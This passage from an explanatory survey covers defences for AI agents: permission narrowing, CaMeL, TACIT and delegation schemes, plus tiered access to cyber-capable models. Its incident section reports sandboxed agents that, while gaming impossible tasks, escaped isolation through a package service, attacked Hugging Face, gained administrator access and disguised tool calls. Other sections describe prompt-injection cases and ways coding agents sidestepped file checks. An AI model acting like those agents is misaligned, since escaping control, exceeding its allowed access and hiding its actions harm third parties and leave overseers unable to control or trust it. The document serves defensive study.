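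The limit holds only if every refund goes through this code and the agent has no other tool that can change the list or the counter. All copies of the agent must also share one counter, since 50 copies, each with its own counter, could lose $100,000 a day. The code has to check and update the counter in a single step. Otherwise, it could check two simultaneous requests against the same count of nine refunds and approve both.

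If nobody notices the fraud for 30 days, the loss could reach $60,000. The cap also doesn't prevent other harms, such as an email that reveals a customer's test results. Some honest customers will have to wait for an employee, including anyone with a $250 claim and the eleventh person to ask for a refund in a day.

### Narrowing permissions automatically

Fixed rules suit a job that stays the same, but a general assistant needs different permissions for each request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a policy for each task, while ordinary code checks every call against it. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. Once the agent has read the list, the model proposes further permissions, such as reading recent mail and posting a summary to the company chat.

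A program that settles logical questions mechanically, known as an SMT solver, then compares the proposed policy $P'$ with the current one, $P$. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that $P$ allows, Progent applies the change automatically when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

An expansion needs approval. If deceptive text in one of the emails leads the model to propose a permission that allows forwarding the inbox to a stranger, the solver identifies the proposal as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

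Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with injected instructions. Without Progent, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded, and with it only 1.0% did. On another benchmark, ASB, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. However, Progent approved every expansion automatically in these tests, so the results depended on the model writing sensible policies, and the solver's guarantee did not apply. On AgentDojo, refusing all expansions stopped slightly more attacks, and a human reviewer stopped them all.

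Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, keep the model out of the decision. They build on OAuth, a standard that lets one application use a person's account on another service without learning the password. Each service divides access into scopes, such as reading mail or sending it. MiniScope looks for the least powerful set of scopes that covers the tools in the agent's plan. In simplified form, it solves

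$$\min_x \sum_s w_s x_s \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s \ni t} x_s \geq 1 \;\text{ for every tool } t \text{ in the plan}$$

Here $x_s$ is 1 if the set includes scope $s$ and 0 if not, and the weight $w_s$ is larger for scopes that allow more tools. Suppose a reading scope covers 5 tools, a sending scope covers 2, and full access covers 40, and each scope's weight is the number of tools it covers. An agent that has to read and answer a message then gets the reading and sending scopes, with a total weight of 7, instead of full access, with a weight of 40. The user approves any new scopes, and MiniScope hides the user's credentials from the agent.

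In tests with artificial requests for ten real applications, MiniScope increased running time by 1–6%. When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the permissions, proprietary models scored 70–83% for optimality and open ones 20–34%. MiniScope does not prevent misuse within a scope, so once the user has allowed the agent to send mail, an injected instruction can make it email anyone.

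Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, narrow the tool list instead. Their method, RACG, keeps a risky tool hidden from the model until the task needs it and someone or something has authorised its use. A risky tool $i$ can appear at step $t$ only if

$$R_i \subseteq s_t \quad \text{and} \quad \alpha_i \subseteq s_t$$

where $s_t$ is the set of facts established so far, $R_i$ the facts the tool needs in order to run, and $\alpha_i$ the facts that authorise its use. A tool for sending email might need a finished draft and a confirmed recipient. The table shows results for a simulated agent that obeys every injected instruction for which it has the tool. It completed all its legitimate tasks under each method.

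| Tools the agent can see | Average number of risky tools visible | Injected instructions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26 | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% |
| Tools that could run at this step | 1.51 | 75% |
| Next tool on the shortest route to the goal | 0.20 | 25% |
| RACG | 0.18 | 0% |

Hiding nine-tenths of the risky tools made no difference by itself, because the tool the attacker wanted was still visible at the critical moment. When seven real language models replaced the simulated agent, RACG reduced injected high-risk calls from 25% to zero, and the models still completed every task that needed authorisation.

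The benchmark is artificial, and the 25% reflects its design, since 20 of the 80 tasks offered a risky shortcut. When Iyer and Suresh Babu let the injected text forge the authorising facts, the rate returned to 25%. Some of those facts are also weak evidence of consent, since the benchmark treats reading an email as approval to delete it. Like any tool list, RACG doesn't check a call's arguments, so a company would still need a program such as ScopeGate to check them.

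### Permissions that are too wide

In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan writes that companies typically set up an agent with every credential its role might ever need. Zhu and colleagues found excess permissions in six real connectors between assistants and other services. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists places to limit access besides the tool list and the arguments, including the amount of data a tool returns to the model and the permissions an agent passes to its helpers. It also recommends that tests measure wrongly refused calls and the burden on users, as well as the attacks prevented.

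An agent's access can also become too broad over time. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call from keeping an agent's privileges minimal throughout its work. An assistant that gains access to the payroll for one report and keeps it for a year may pass the check on every call it makes that year.

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that a task may not have a single "least" privilege. To find the date of a meeting, for instance, an assistant could read the calendar or search the mailbox. Either permission is enough, and neither includes the other. MiniScope's weights would determine which one to grant, but somebody has to decide whether a calendar is more private than a mailbox.

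Calls that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination. Adam and colleagues describe a programmer who asks an agent to copy a settings file into a project and later to publish the project. If the file contains a secret key, the agent publishes the key too. The researchers compared safeguards on three such situations, each with a harmless and a harmful version. A sandbox with one fixed policy stopped only one of the three harmful versions and blocked one of the harmless ones. A sandbox with a new policy for each call handled all six versions correctly, but the researchers assumed that something would supply correct policies. CaMeL, an agent design, addresses this problem more systematically by tracking where data comes from.

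### Tired approvers and policies written by models

Zhu and colleagues describe some products that ask for approval of every call, some that ask only about risky calls, and some that ask once, when the user connects a service. Frequent requests interrupt people and make them less attentive. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation 18–60% of the time, depending on the type of user. At that rate, an employee who gave the assistant 50 tasks a day might see 9 to 30 requests. Someone who reads only one in five carefully will catch about a fifth of the bad ones. Adam and colleagues note that careful readers can also miss a problem if they don't understand what a technical command will do.

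Progent needs user approval less often, since only 6% of policy updates in the AgentDojo tests were expansions. But Shi and colleagues concede that a user who approves the wrong expansion, or describes a task vaguely, can still give an agent too much access.

Progent has a model write the policy, which conflicts with Mellafe Zuvic's rule that no model output should influence it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) partly supports the rule, and warns that hostile text in a tool's results may lead Progent's update mechanism to relax its restrictions. The two positions are compatible if people set the outer limits and the model can only narrow them. Progent allows this, because an operator can write general rules that no task-specific policy can weaken. The diagnostics company could put its list of approved accounts in these general rules and let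 the model decide which of them a task needs.

A model that reviews calls instead of writing policies has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues found that one such permission monitor received text the agent controlled, so the agent could influence its own reviewer.

### When isolation fails

Li and colleagues judge safeguards by three classical criteria: a program must not be able to bypass the check, it must not be able to tamper with the check, and the check must be simple enough to verify. A sandbox around the whole agent can meet all three, while a rule in the system prompt meets none. In tests of three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI), the checks on file access applied to individual tools, so when the file tool blocked a write, the agent could write the file with a command-line instruction instead. The tests examined where the boundaries were but did not measure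 how often an attacker could cross them.

In July 2026, isolation failed on a much larger scale. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of the usual safeguards off. Tens of thousands of agents worked in separate sandboxes, without internet access or any approved way to communicate. But they all installed software packages through a shared service. OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine the incident. According to their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents used the package service to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

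No one had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many of them had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concludes that they attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. They had already found a way to produce the right answers but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As in the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5, some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway.

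OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents reached the internet through the package service. The service had internet access for downloads, and the agents got it to send other requests for them. It was a confused deputy, and this time the agents exploited it. An access matrix would have listed no right for the agents to use the internet or contact each other. Miller's topology-based bound would have included both, because the agents could reach the internet and each other through the shared service. Some agents then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online.

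OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage of the package service in early July did not know how significant this was. They rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and the agents soon had a new message board. A security alert led to an investigation on July 19. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect customer data. It has since begun to build more isolated sandboxes, restrict internet access further and spend more on monitoring the agents' reasoning.

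METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, but these agents were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, the agents being investigated had disguised some of their tool calls as different commands. An operator who wants to know what an agent did therefore needs code outside the agent's reach to log each call at the point where it takes effect.

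## Agent designs that use object capabilities

A gate that checks each tool call works well when a company can list the permitted values in advance. The diagnostics company can do this for its suppliers' bank accounts, but not for the right recipients of every document. Whether the assistant may email a contract to an address depends on who may read the contract and where the address came from, and the call contains neither fact. Several agent designs keep such facts attached to the data, or give the agent's code only the references it needs, so their protection doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack.

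### One request in CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to send Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting. The user adds that Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

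1. A planning model reads the user's words and the descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and stores each result in a variable that the planning model never sees.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the notes and extracts the address and the document's name. It has no tools, so it can only return values.
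4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the tags and allows or refuses the call.

The program looks roughly like this:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
address  = quarantined_model(notes, "Bob's email address")
title    = quarantined_model(notes, "the document Bob asked for")
document = fetch_document(title)
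send_email(to = address, attachment = document)
```

Suppose someone has hidden an instruction in the notes telling the assistant to delete the user's files. The quarantined model may treat it as genuine, but the program contains no deletion step and the quarantined model can't add one. Separating the two models, as Willison proposed in 2023, is enough to provide this protection.

The separation doesn't help if the sentence gives a false address for Bob. The program would run as planned and send the document to the attacker. CaMeL's tags deal with this case. In simplified form, if the interpreter computes a value $v$ from $v_1, \dots, v_n$, its sources $S$ and permitted readers $R$ are

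$$S(v) = \bigcup_i S(v_i), \qquad R(v) = \bigcap_i R(v_i)$$

Suppose the user, Bob and Carol may read the stored document, but only the user and Bob may read the notes that supplied its title. The tag on `document` then permits only the user and Bob to read it. A policy can refuse to send the document to anyone else, or ask the user first. The attacker's address is not among the permitted readers, however convincing the sentence was. A false title could still cause Bob to receive the wrong document if the policy let him read that one too.

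The CaMeL paper calls these tags capabilities, giving the word a third meaning. An object capability gives its holder the right to do something, while a tag restricts what anyone may do with a piece of data. The tags come from information-flow control, which Dorothy Denning gave a mathematical basis in 1976.

### What the protection costs

CaMeL stops nearly every attack in AgentDojo, but the share of legitimate tasks it completes varies widely with the model and the type of task. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists results from CaMeL's developers for two models. With OpenAI's o4-mini-high, one of 963 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 62.5% to 81.4% of the tasks in each of four groups. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed about half the tasks in three groups and 1.4% of the travel tasks.

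Other researchers who reran CaMeL got less favourable results. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 tasks when nobody was attacking, while the paper's own system completed 59. The researchers were comparing CaMeL with their own rival system, so the gap may partly reflect how well they adapted CaMeL.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs with its policies on and about twice that share with them off, so the policies reduced task completion much more than writing the plan in advance did. Garby and colleagues also found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, a normal plan for the task would not contain the tools the attacker needed. Planning in advance should defeat those attacks without any tags,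 so a high overall score on this benchmark is weak evidence that the policies work.

Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, and Willison worries that users asked to approve too many exceptions will start to approve everything.

### Secrets that escape the tags

The tags protect data only if the interpreter applies them correctly, which is harder than it looks. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL could lose track of a secret when a program skips an instruction. A program of the following kind, based on an example from the 1970s, reveals whether a customer's balance is above a threshold:

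```
tmp  = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich")
```

If the balance is high, the third line sets `tmp` to False and the interpreter tags `tmp` as secret. The program then skips the fourth line, so `rich` stays True and keeps its public tag, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, `rich` becomes False and no email goes out. Either way, the outsider learns whether the balance is high, although the interpreter never detected a secret value reaching the email tool.

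Another leak comes from the code that reruns failed programs. A policy may refuse a call only when some secret condition holds, so the refusal reveals one bit. If a program can be rerun with a different condition each time, 20 runs are enough to find the exact value of a balance of up to about a million euros. An attacker who controls only the meeting notes can't write such programs, because the planning model writes them. The gaps matter more if the planning model is careless or compromised.

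Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every operation carries the tags forward, and proved its main security property with the proof checker Lean. Roughly, for any two secrets $s_1$ and $s_2$ and any output $o$ that an outsider can observe,

$$P(o \mid s_1) = P(o \mid s_2)$$

The secret therefore has no effect on what the outsider sees, except perhaps on whether the program finishes. The same theorem covers the effect of untrusted data on trusted actions. A program can make an exception with the `endorse` instruction, which marks untrusted data as trusted but leaves its secrecy tag in place. A reviewer can search a program for every use of `endorse`.

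An agent built in this language completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs, both on a task in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill by following instructions in a file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the agent had endorsed them. The proof holds in such a case, but it can't establish that a file the program trusts is trustworthy.

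### Capabilities that a compiler tracks

TACIT, a system by Odersky and colleagues, is closer to Miller's object-capability model. The agent writes programs in Scala 3 and can affect files, other programs and the network only through references that a library gives it. Before a program runs, a compiler checks it and determines which of these references each function could use.

Suppose the diagnostics company asks an agent to process patients' test results without letting the agent's model, which runs on another company's computers, see them. The library returns the file in a sealed container called `Classified`:

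```
val results = readClassified("results.txt")
results.map(text => text.length)                       // accepted
results.map(text => { mail.send(text); text.length })  // rejected
```

The operation `map` applies a function to the sealed contents and seals the result, but it accepts only functions that hold no capabilities. The function on the second line has type `String -> Int`, meaning that it turns text into a number and does nothing else. The function on the third line uses `mail`, so its type is `String ->{mail} Int` and the compiler rejects the program. The agent can also ask a separate, trusted model to summarize sealed text, and the summary comes back sealed. If the agent prints the result, the user sees the contents and the agent receives only asterisks.

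The compiler also limits how long a reference lasts. A program can open a folder for one block of code, and the compiler rejects code that carries the reference out of that block. Miller's caretaker withdraws access while a program is running, whereas the compiler checks before the program runs that it won't use the reference after the block ends. For this to work, the agent's code can't use the features of Scala that let a program hide from the compiler which references it holds, such as unchecked type conversions.

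Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project that contained a folder of secrets. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, and added 11 requests in which the user asked for the secrets directly or posed as someone entitled to them. The table shows the share of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output.

| Model and type of trial | Sealed secrets | Ordinary text |
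|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, injections (120) | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, malicious requests (11) | 100% | 81.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5, injections (120) | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, malicious requests (11) | 100% | 27.3% |

The perfect scores mostly confirm that the compiler works as intended. The results on ordinary tasks are more informative because they show that the agents could still work. With sealed secrets, Sonnet completed 99.2% of these tasks and MiniMax 90.0%, both at least slightly better than without sealed secrets.

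Writing Scala did little harm to models' scores in other tests. On simulated customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary tool calls, and on a set of real programming problems MiniMax's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. On AgentDojo, TACIT stopped all but one of 1,926 attacks. Odersky and colleagues describe the number of completed tasks as comparable to CaMeL's, but this is generous to TACIT. With o4-mini-high, its completion rate was lower than CaMeL's in all four task groups, by 3 points in banking and 29 in office work. With Gemini, it was higher in two groups and lower in two.

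TACIT lets the agent read untrusted text and decide what to do next, as an ordinary agent does, so an injected instruction can still lead it to misuse any reference it holds. For example, the agent could email a stranger data that nobody had sealed.

### When one agent instructs another

Companies increasingly divide work between agents, with one agent instructing several specialists. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent hands over to the next, even if every agent uses CaMeL.

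In a demonstration, a coordinating agent had to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. It got the data from a database agent and passed the summary to a messaging agent. Someone had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. Neither the database agent nor the coordinator followed it, since their planning models never received it. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's words, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added the email to its plan.

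The remedy is to send instructions and data separately. The coordinator writes "send the attached text to the attached recipient", and the text is passed as a tagged variable that the next planning model can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time across five models with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0% with the new method. None of the 949 attacks worked on GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so they were too weak to test the defences on that model.

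Separating instructions from data protects each agent's plan, but the coordinator also has to decide how much authority to hand over. A format for access keys called the macaroon, which dates from 2014, already allows a holder to pass on a weaker key. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, describes it as the closest ancestor of newer schemes for agents. A macaroon carries a list of conditions, or caveats, and a code that depends on all of them:

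$$\sigma_0 = \text{HMAC}(K, \text{id}), \qquad \sigma_i = \text{HMAC}(\sigma_{i-1}, c_i)$$

Here $K$ is a secret key that only the service knows, $c_i$ is the $i$-th caveat, and HMAC is a function that combines a key and a text into a short code that is impractical to reverse. If the assistant has a macaroon for paying invoices, it can add the caveat "at most €1,000", compute the new code from the old one, and give the result to another agent. That agent can add further caveats but can't remove this one, because doing so would require the earlier code. The accounting system uses $K$ to recompute the chain and checks every caveat. Anyone who copies a basic macaroon can use it, as with other access keys made of text.

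### Grants that shrink and expire

DelegateGuard, from October 2026, ties each grant to one agent and one purpose. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, define a grant as a holder, a purpose $p$, the kinds of data $L$ it covers, the permitted operations $O$, the permitted destinations $S$, and the number $d$ of further times the authority may pass to another agent. An agent may create a grant for another agent only if

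$$p' \preceq p, \quad L' \subseteq L, \quad O' \subseteq O, \quad S' \subseteq S, \quad d' < d$$

where the primes mark the new grant and $p' \preceq p$ means that the new purpose falls within the old one. Ordinary code outside the models checks these conditions, and also checks every later action against the grant.

Suppose an agent that summarises a customer's contract asks another agent to format the summary. The formatting agent receives a grant to transform that contract's text and return it to the user. If the contract contains an instruction to send the text to a website, the code blocks any attempt to follow it, because the website isn't a permitted destination. If the user cancels the task, the original grant and every grant derived from it stop working, including those of agents that haven't started yet.

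In one test, Tran-Truong and colleagues compared DelegateGuard with a fixed list of permitted destinations. The list allowed five actions after the user had cancelled the task and five that sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard stopped all ten. In a longer simulation with a small open model, it reduced leaks from 38 of 45 attacked tasks to 9, and the agents completed all 45 harmless versions. Each check took one or two microseconds. The researchers designed the tasks and attacks themselves, and most of the blocked actions broke a rule written explicitly in the code, so these results are weak evidence of how well DelegateGuard would stop attackers who study the system first.

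AgentCap (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, *AGENTCAP*, November 2026) issues a signed token for each tool call. In one example policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and works once. The token names the agent, the session, the action and the resource. AgentCap also checks where sensitive values came from. It accepts a payment's recipient if the name appears in the user's request, and refuses if the name appears only in untrusted text such as a transaction record.

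An agent can pass on a token for the same action and resource, with a budget no larger and a lifetime no longer than its own. This rule limits each recipient separately, so an agent with a budget of one payment could in principle give five others a budget of one each. The gateway would also have to count their payments together, just as copies of a refund agent need a shared counter.

The table shows results before and after adding AgentCap, on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another set of prompt-injection tests.

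| Benchmark | Model | Successful attacks | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 69.9% |

When there was no attack, AgentCap reduced task completion by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points, and each security check took less than a fifth of a millisecond. The results are good for so small a loss, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the AgentDojo policies from descriptions of the tools and of the users' tasks. A company rarely knows so fully what its staff will ask for. The researchers also left attackers who adapt to the system for future work.

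AgentCap lowers an agent's trust score by 30% after each refusal or other anomaly. With the default settings, three anomalies lower the score from 0.8 to about 0.27, and an agent whose score falls below 0.3 loses all its tokens. This contains an agent that keeps probing for a weakness, but an attacker might also use it to disable a working agent with three planted requests.

### What the guarantees cover

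Each design offers a firm guarantee about a limited set of events, and only under certain conditions.

| Design | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Untrusted text can't add a tool call to the plan, and every call meets the policy | One agent, correct policies, and tags that follow every flow of data |
| TACIT | Sealed data doesn't reach the agent's model or an unauthorised destination | Someone has marked the right files, and outside programs and timing signals don't leak |
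| DelegateGuard | Every movement of data rests on an active chain of narrowing grants from the user | Correct labels and original grant, and no route around the check |
| AgentCap | Every tool call meets the policy in force | Correct policy and labels, and no route around the gateway |

None of the guarantees covers whether an answer is true. If an injected sentence makes the quarantined model summarise a bad contract as a good one, CaMeL can show the user the false summary without breaking any rule. Some of the attacks that still worked against AgentCap aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which a gate on tool calls can't prevent.

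The designs also give little protection against the real user. CaMeL treats the user's words as trusted, so it will plan a harmful task as faithfully as a harmless one unless the planning model refuses or a policy forbids a step. TACIT did withstand malicious requests in its tests, but it hides sealed data from the agent's model and still shows it on the user's screen. An employee who asks for dangerous virology information needs only an answer, which the model can give without using a tool or a sealed file.

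Leaks through permitted channels are harder to prevent. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a system like theirs, which checks the holder, purpose, data labels, operation and destination but not the text itself, cannot distinguish a leak from a harmless message when those properties match. For example, if it lets an agent post a harmless comment on a public website, it must also allow a comment that has the same properties but contains a secret. All nine leaks in the simulation happened this way, in a task where the agent reviewed software in public. A filter that searched outgoing text for the secret stopped every leak in a related test, but it also blocked four of five legitimate messages. The data labels were another weakness. In DelegateGuard's design, trusted software attaches them, but in some tests the agent declared its own labels and could leave them out.

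A badly written policy can undo any of these designs. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one external web address to the original grant for convenience, successful attacks in their basic test rose from 0 to 30 out of 45, even though the code worked correctly. Most other mistakes they tried either made no difference or blocked legitimate work, which someone would soon notice.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

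CaMeL's strongest protection comes from planning before reading untrusted data, but many useful tasks don't allow this. If a user asks the assistant to deal with whatever is in the inbox, the steps depend on the messages. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the two-model design to agents that operate a computer's screen, acknowledges that it offers no solution when untrusted data specifies the actions. Most of the failures in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests happened because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data. It might discover halfway through that it needed another tool and have no way to call it.

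A planning model can also write a plan that follows the design's rules but defeats its purpose. In the banking tests by Garby and colleagues, a user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With CaMeL's policies turned off, the planning model wrote a program that turned each kind of instruction in the file into the matching tool call. The plan was fixed in advance, as CaMeL requires, but the contents of the attacker's file determined which tools it called.

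One reply is that stronger models write better plans, with branches for more of the situations that might arise. There is some evidence for this. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the success rate of five models by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. That is still a large loss, and better planning can't help when the user has asked for whatever actions the data specifies.

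Garby and colleagues instead let a program endorse particular data. Without this option, their agent completed noticeably fewer tasks, because some tasks require acting on a file's contents. Endorsement makes the decision to trust the file explicit, but both successful attacks on their agent exploited it. TACIT and AgentCap avoid the problem by letting the agent read first and decide afterwards. They give up the protection of a fixed plan, so their references, labels and policies must stop every attack that the plan would have stopped.

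When an agent can plan a task in advance, software can also check the whole plan before anything happens. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates CaMeL's program into a diagram of all the paths it could take and searches for one that breaks a rule. The diagnostics company could require that, on every path, an employee's approval comes before any payment to a new account. CaMeL's own policies check one tool call at a time, which makes rules about a whole task awkward to express, especially rules that something must eventually happen, such as closing every ticket the agent opens. If the search finds a bad path, the planning model gets a description of it and can try again before the agent makes any tool calls. The diagram simplifies loops, so the check sometimes rejects a safe plan.

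## Access tiers for verified users

Classifiers and the agent designs that guard against hostile text cannot distinguish a scientist asking how a virus enters human cells from someone asking the same question to plan an attack. A company can get some of the missing information by finding out who the user is. An access tier is a level of model behaviour or ability that a company grants to users who meet a stated condition, such as a verified identity.

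Toby Shevlane described the general approach in *Structured Access* (2022), which proposed that developers let people use a model through a service the developer controls instead of publishing it for anyone to copy. The service limits what users can do with the model and prevents them from modifying it to remove those limits. Because the developer keeps the weights, it can also offer different users different terms and change those terms later.

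### From application to withdrawal

Suppose the security team at the diagnostics company wants to know whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in its laboratory software, but Claude's classifiers keep blocking the work. The team could apply to a programme that Anthropic expanded in October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the process:

1. Application: an administrator describes the team's work and chooses a tier.
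2. Identity check: Anthropic verifies the administrator's identity and the company's legal name, address and registration number.
3. Account security: the company attests that its staff need more than a password to log in and that it replaces its access keys at least every seven days.
4. Changed safeguards: the classifiers block less of the team's cybersecurity work. Safeguards in other fields, such as biology, stay the same.
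5. Logging: Anthropic keeps records of the team's use so that it can look for misuse.
6. Withdrawal: Anthropic can narrow or end the team's access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies.

The programme has three tiers:

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Maximum users per organisation | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
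| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 | None |

On most products, approval has no effect until an administrator assigns the tier to specific staff. In line with the principle of least privilege, Anthropic advises customers to reserve the highest tier for the few people whose work is still blocked in the tier below, and to give no tier to employees who don't do security work.

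### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals from its classifiers. A small group, whose work included authorised attacks on live systems, got a separate model called GPT-5.5-Cyber.

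OpenAI illustrated the levels with two related requests. In the first, a user asks for code that demonstrates a published flaw in common web software. At the standard level, the system flags the request, or the model declines and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks whether an installed version is affected. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 writes the code. In the second, the user asks to try the code on a live website. GPT-5.5 declines even for a verified defender, but GPT-5.5-Cyber prepares the test.

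OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was "primarily trained to be more permissive" and that it didn't expect the model to outperform GPT-5.5 on every cybersecurity test, so the top tier mainly gave users a model that refused fewer requests.

In August, OpenAI introduced a successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and two tiers called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed a set of advanced cybersecurity requests:

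| Model | Tier | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removed the separate filters on cybersecurity requests but left the model's refusal training in place. On this test, removing the filters added only half a percentage point, because the model still refused nearly every request. Further training accounted for most of the difference. However, all the requests were of a kind meant for Daybreak Red, so the test provides little evidence of how useful Blue is for everyday defence.

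GPT-5.6-Cyber differed from GPT-5.6 Sol far more in willingness than in ability. OpenAI also trained it to be more skilled, but the results were mixed. It was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits on one test, and at finding new flaws and judging how serious they were. Sol did better on a harder exploit test with the standard limit of 300 turns, and on a test that involved writing vulnerability reports.

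The newest specialised model may widen the gap in ability. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, from November 5, describes a model that is "more capable at finding and fixing vulnerabilities" and trained to stay within the scope researchers set. OpenAI is therefore trying to make the model more willing to attack systems it has permission to test and less willing to interact with any others.

By November 2026 the tiers had become stricter for the newest models. According to OpenAI's help pages, GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users, and only Red users get fewer refusals. Access to GPT-6 Cyber requires both Red status and a separate approval. Individuals can apply only for Blue.

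Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI also applies the standard safeguards when a customer's program doesn't specify a tier, which is a fail-safe default. With earlier models, such a program got the highest tier available to it. That was a form of ambient authority, because a program in an approved project could use the tier's permissions without asking for them.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

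On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

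The public had no access to Mythos Preview, so Anthropic was restricting access to the capability itself. That changed in June with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the public and restricted versions of one underlying model. Glasswing members got Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a biology programme that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

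Later versions followed the same pattern. By November, security teams and life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through the Cyber and Life Sciences Verification Programs, and Anthropic was moving Glasswing's members to Specialized Access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened.

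### One model, two ways in

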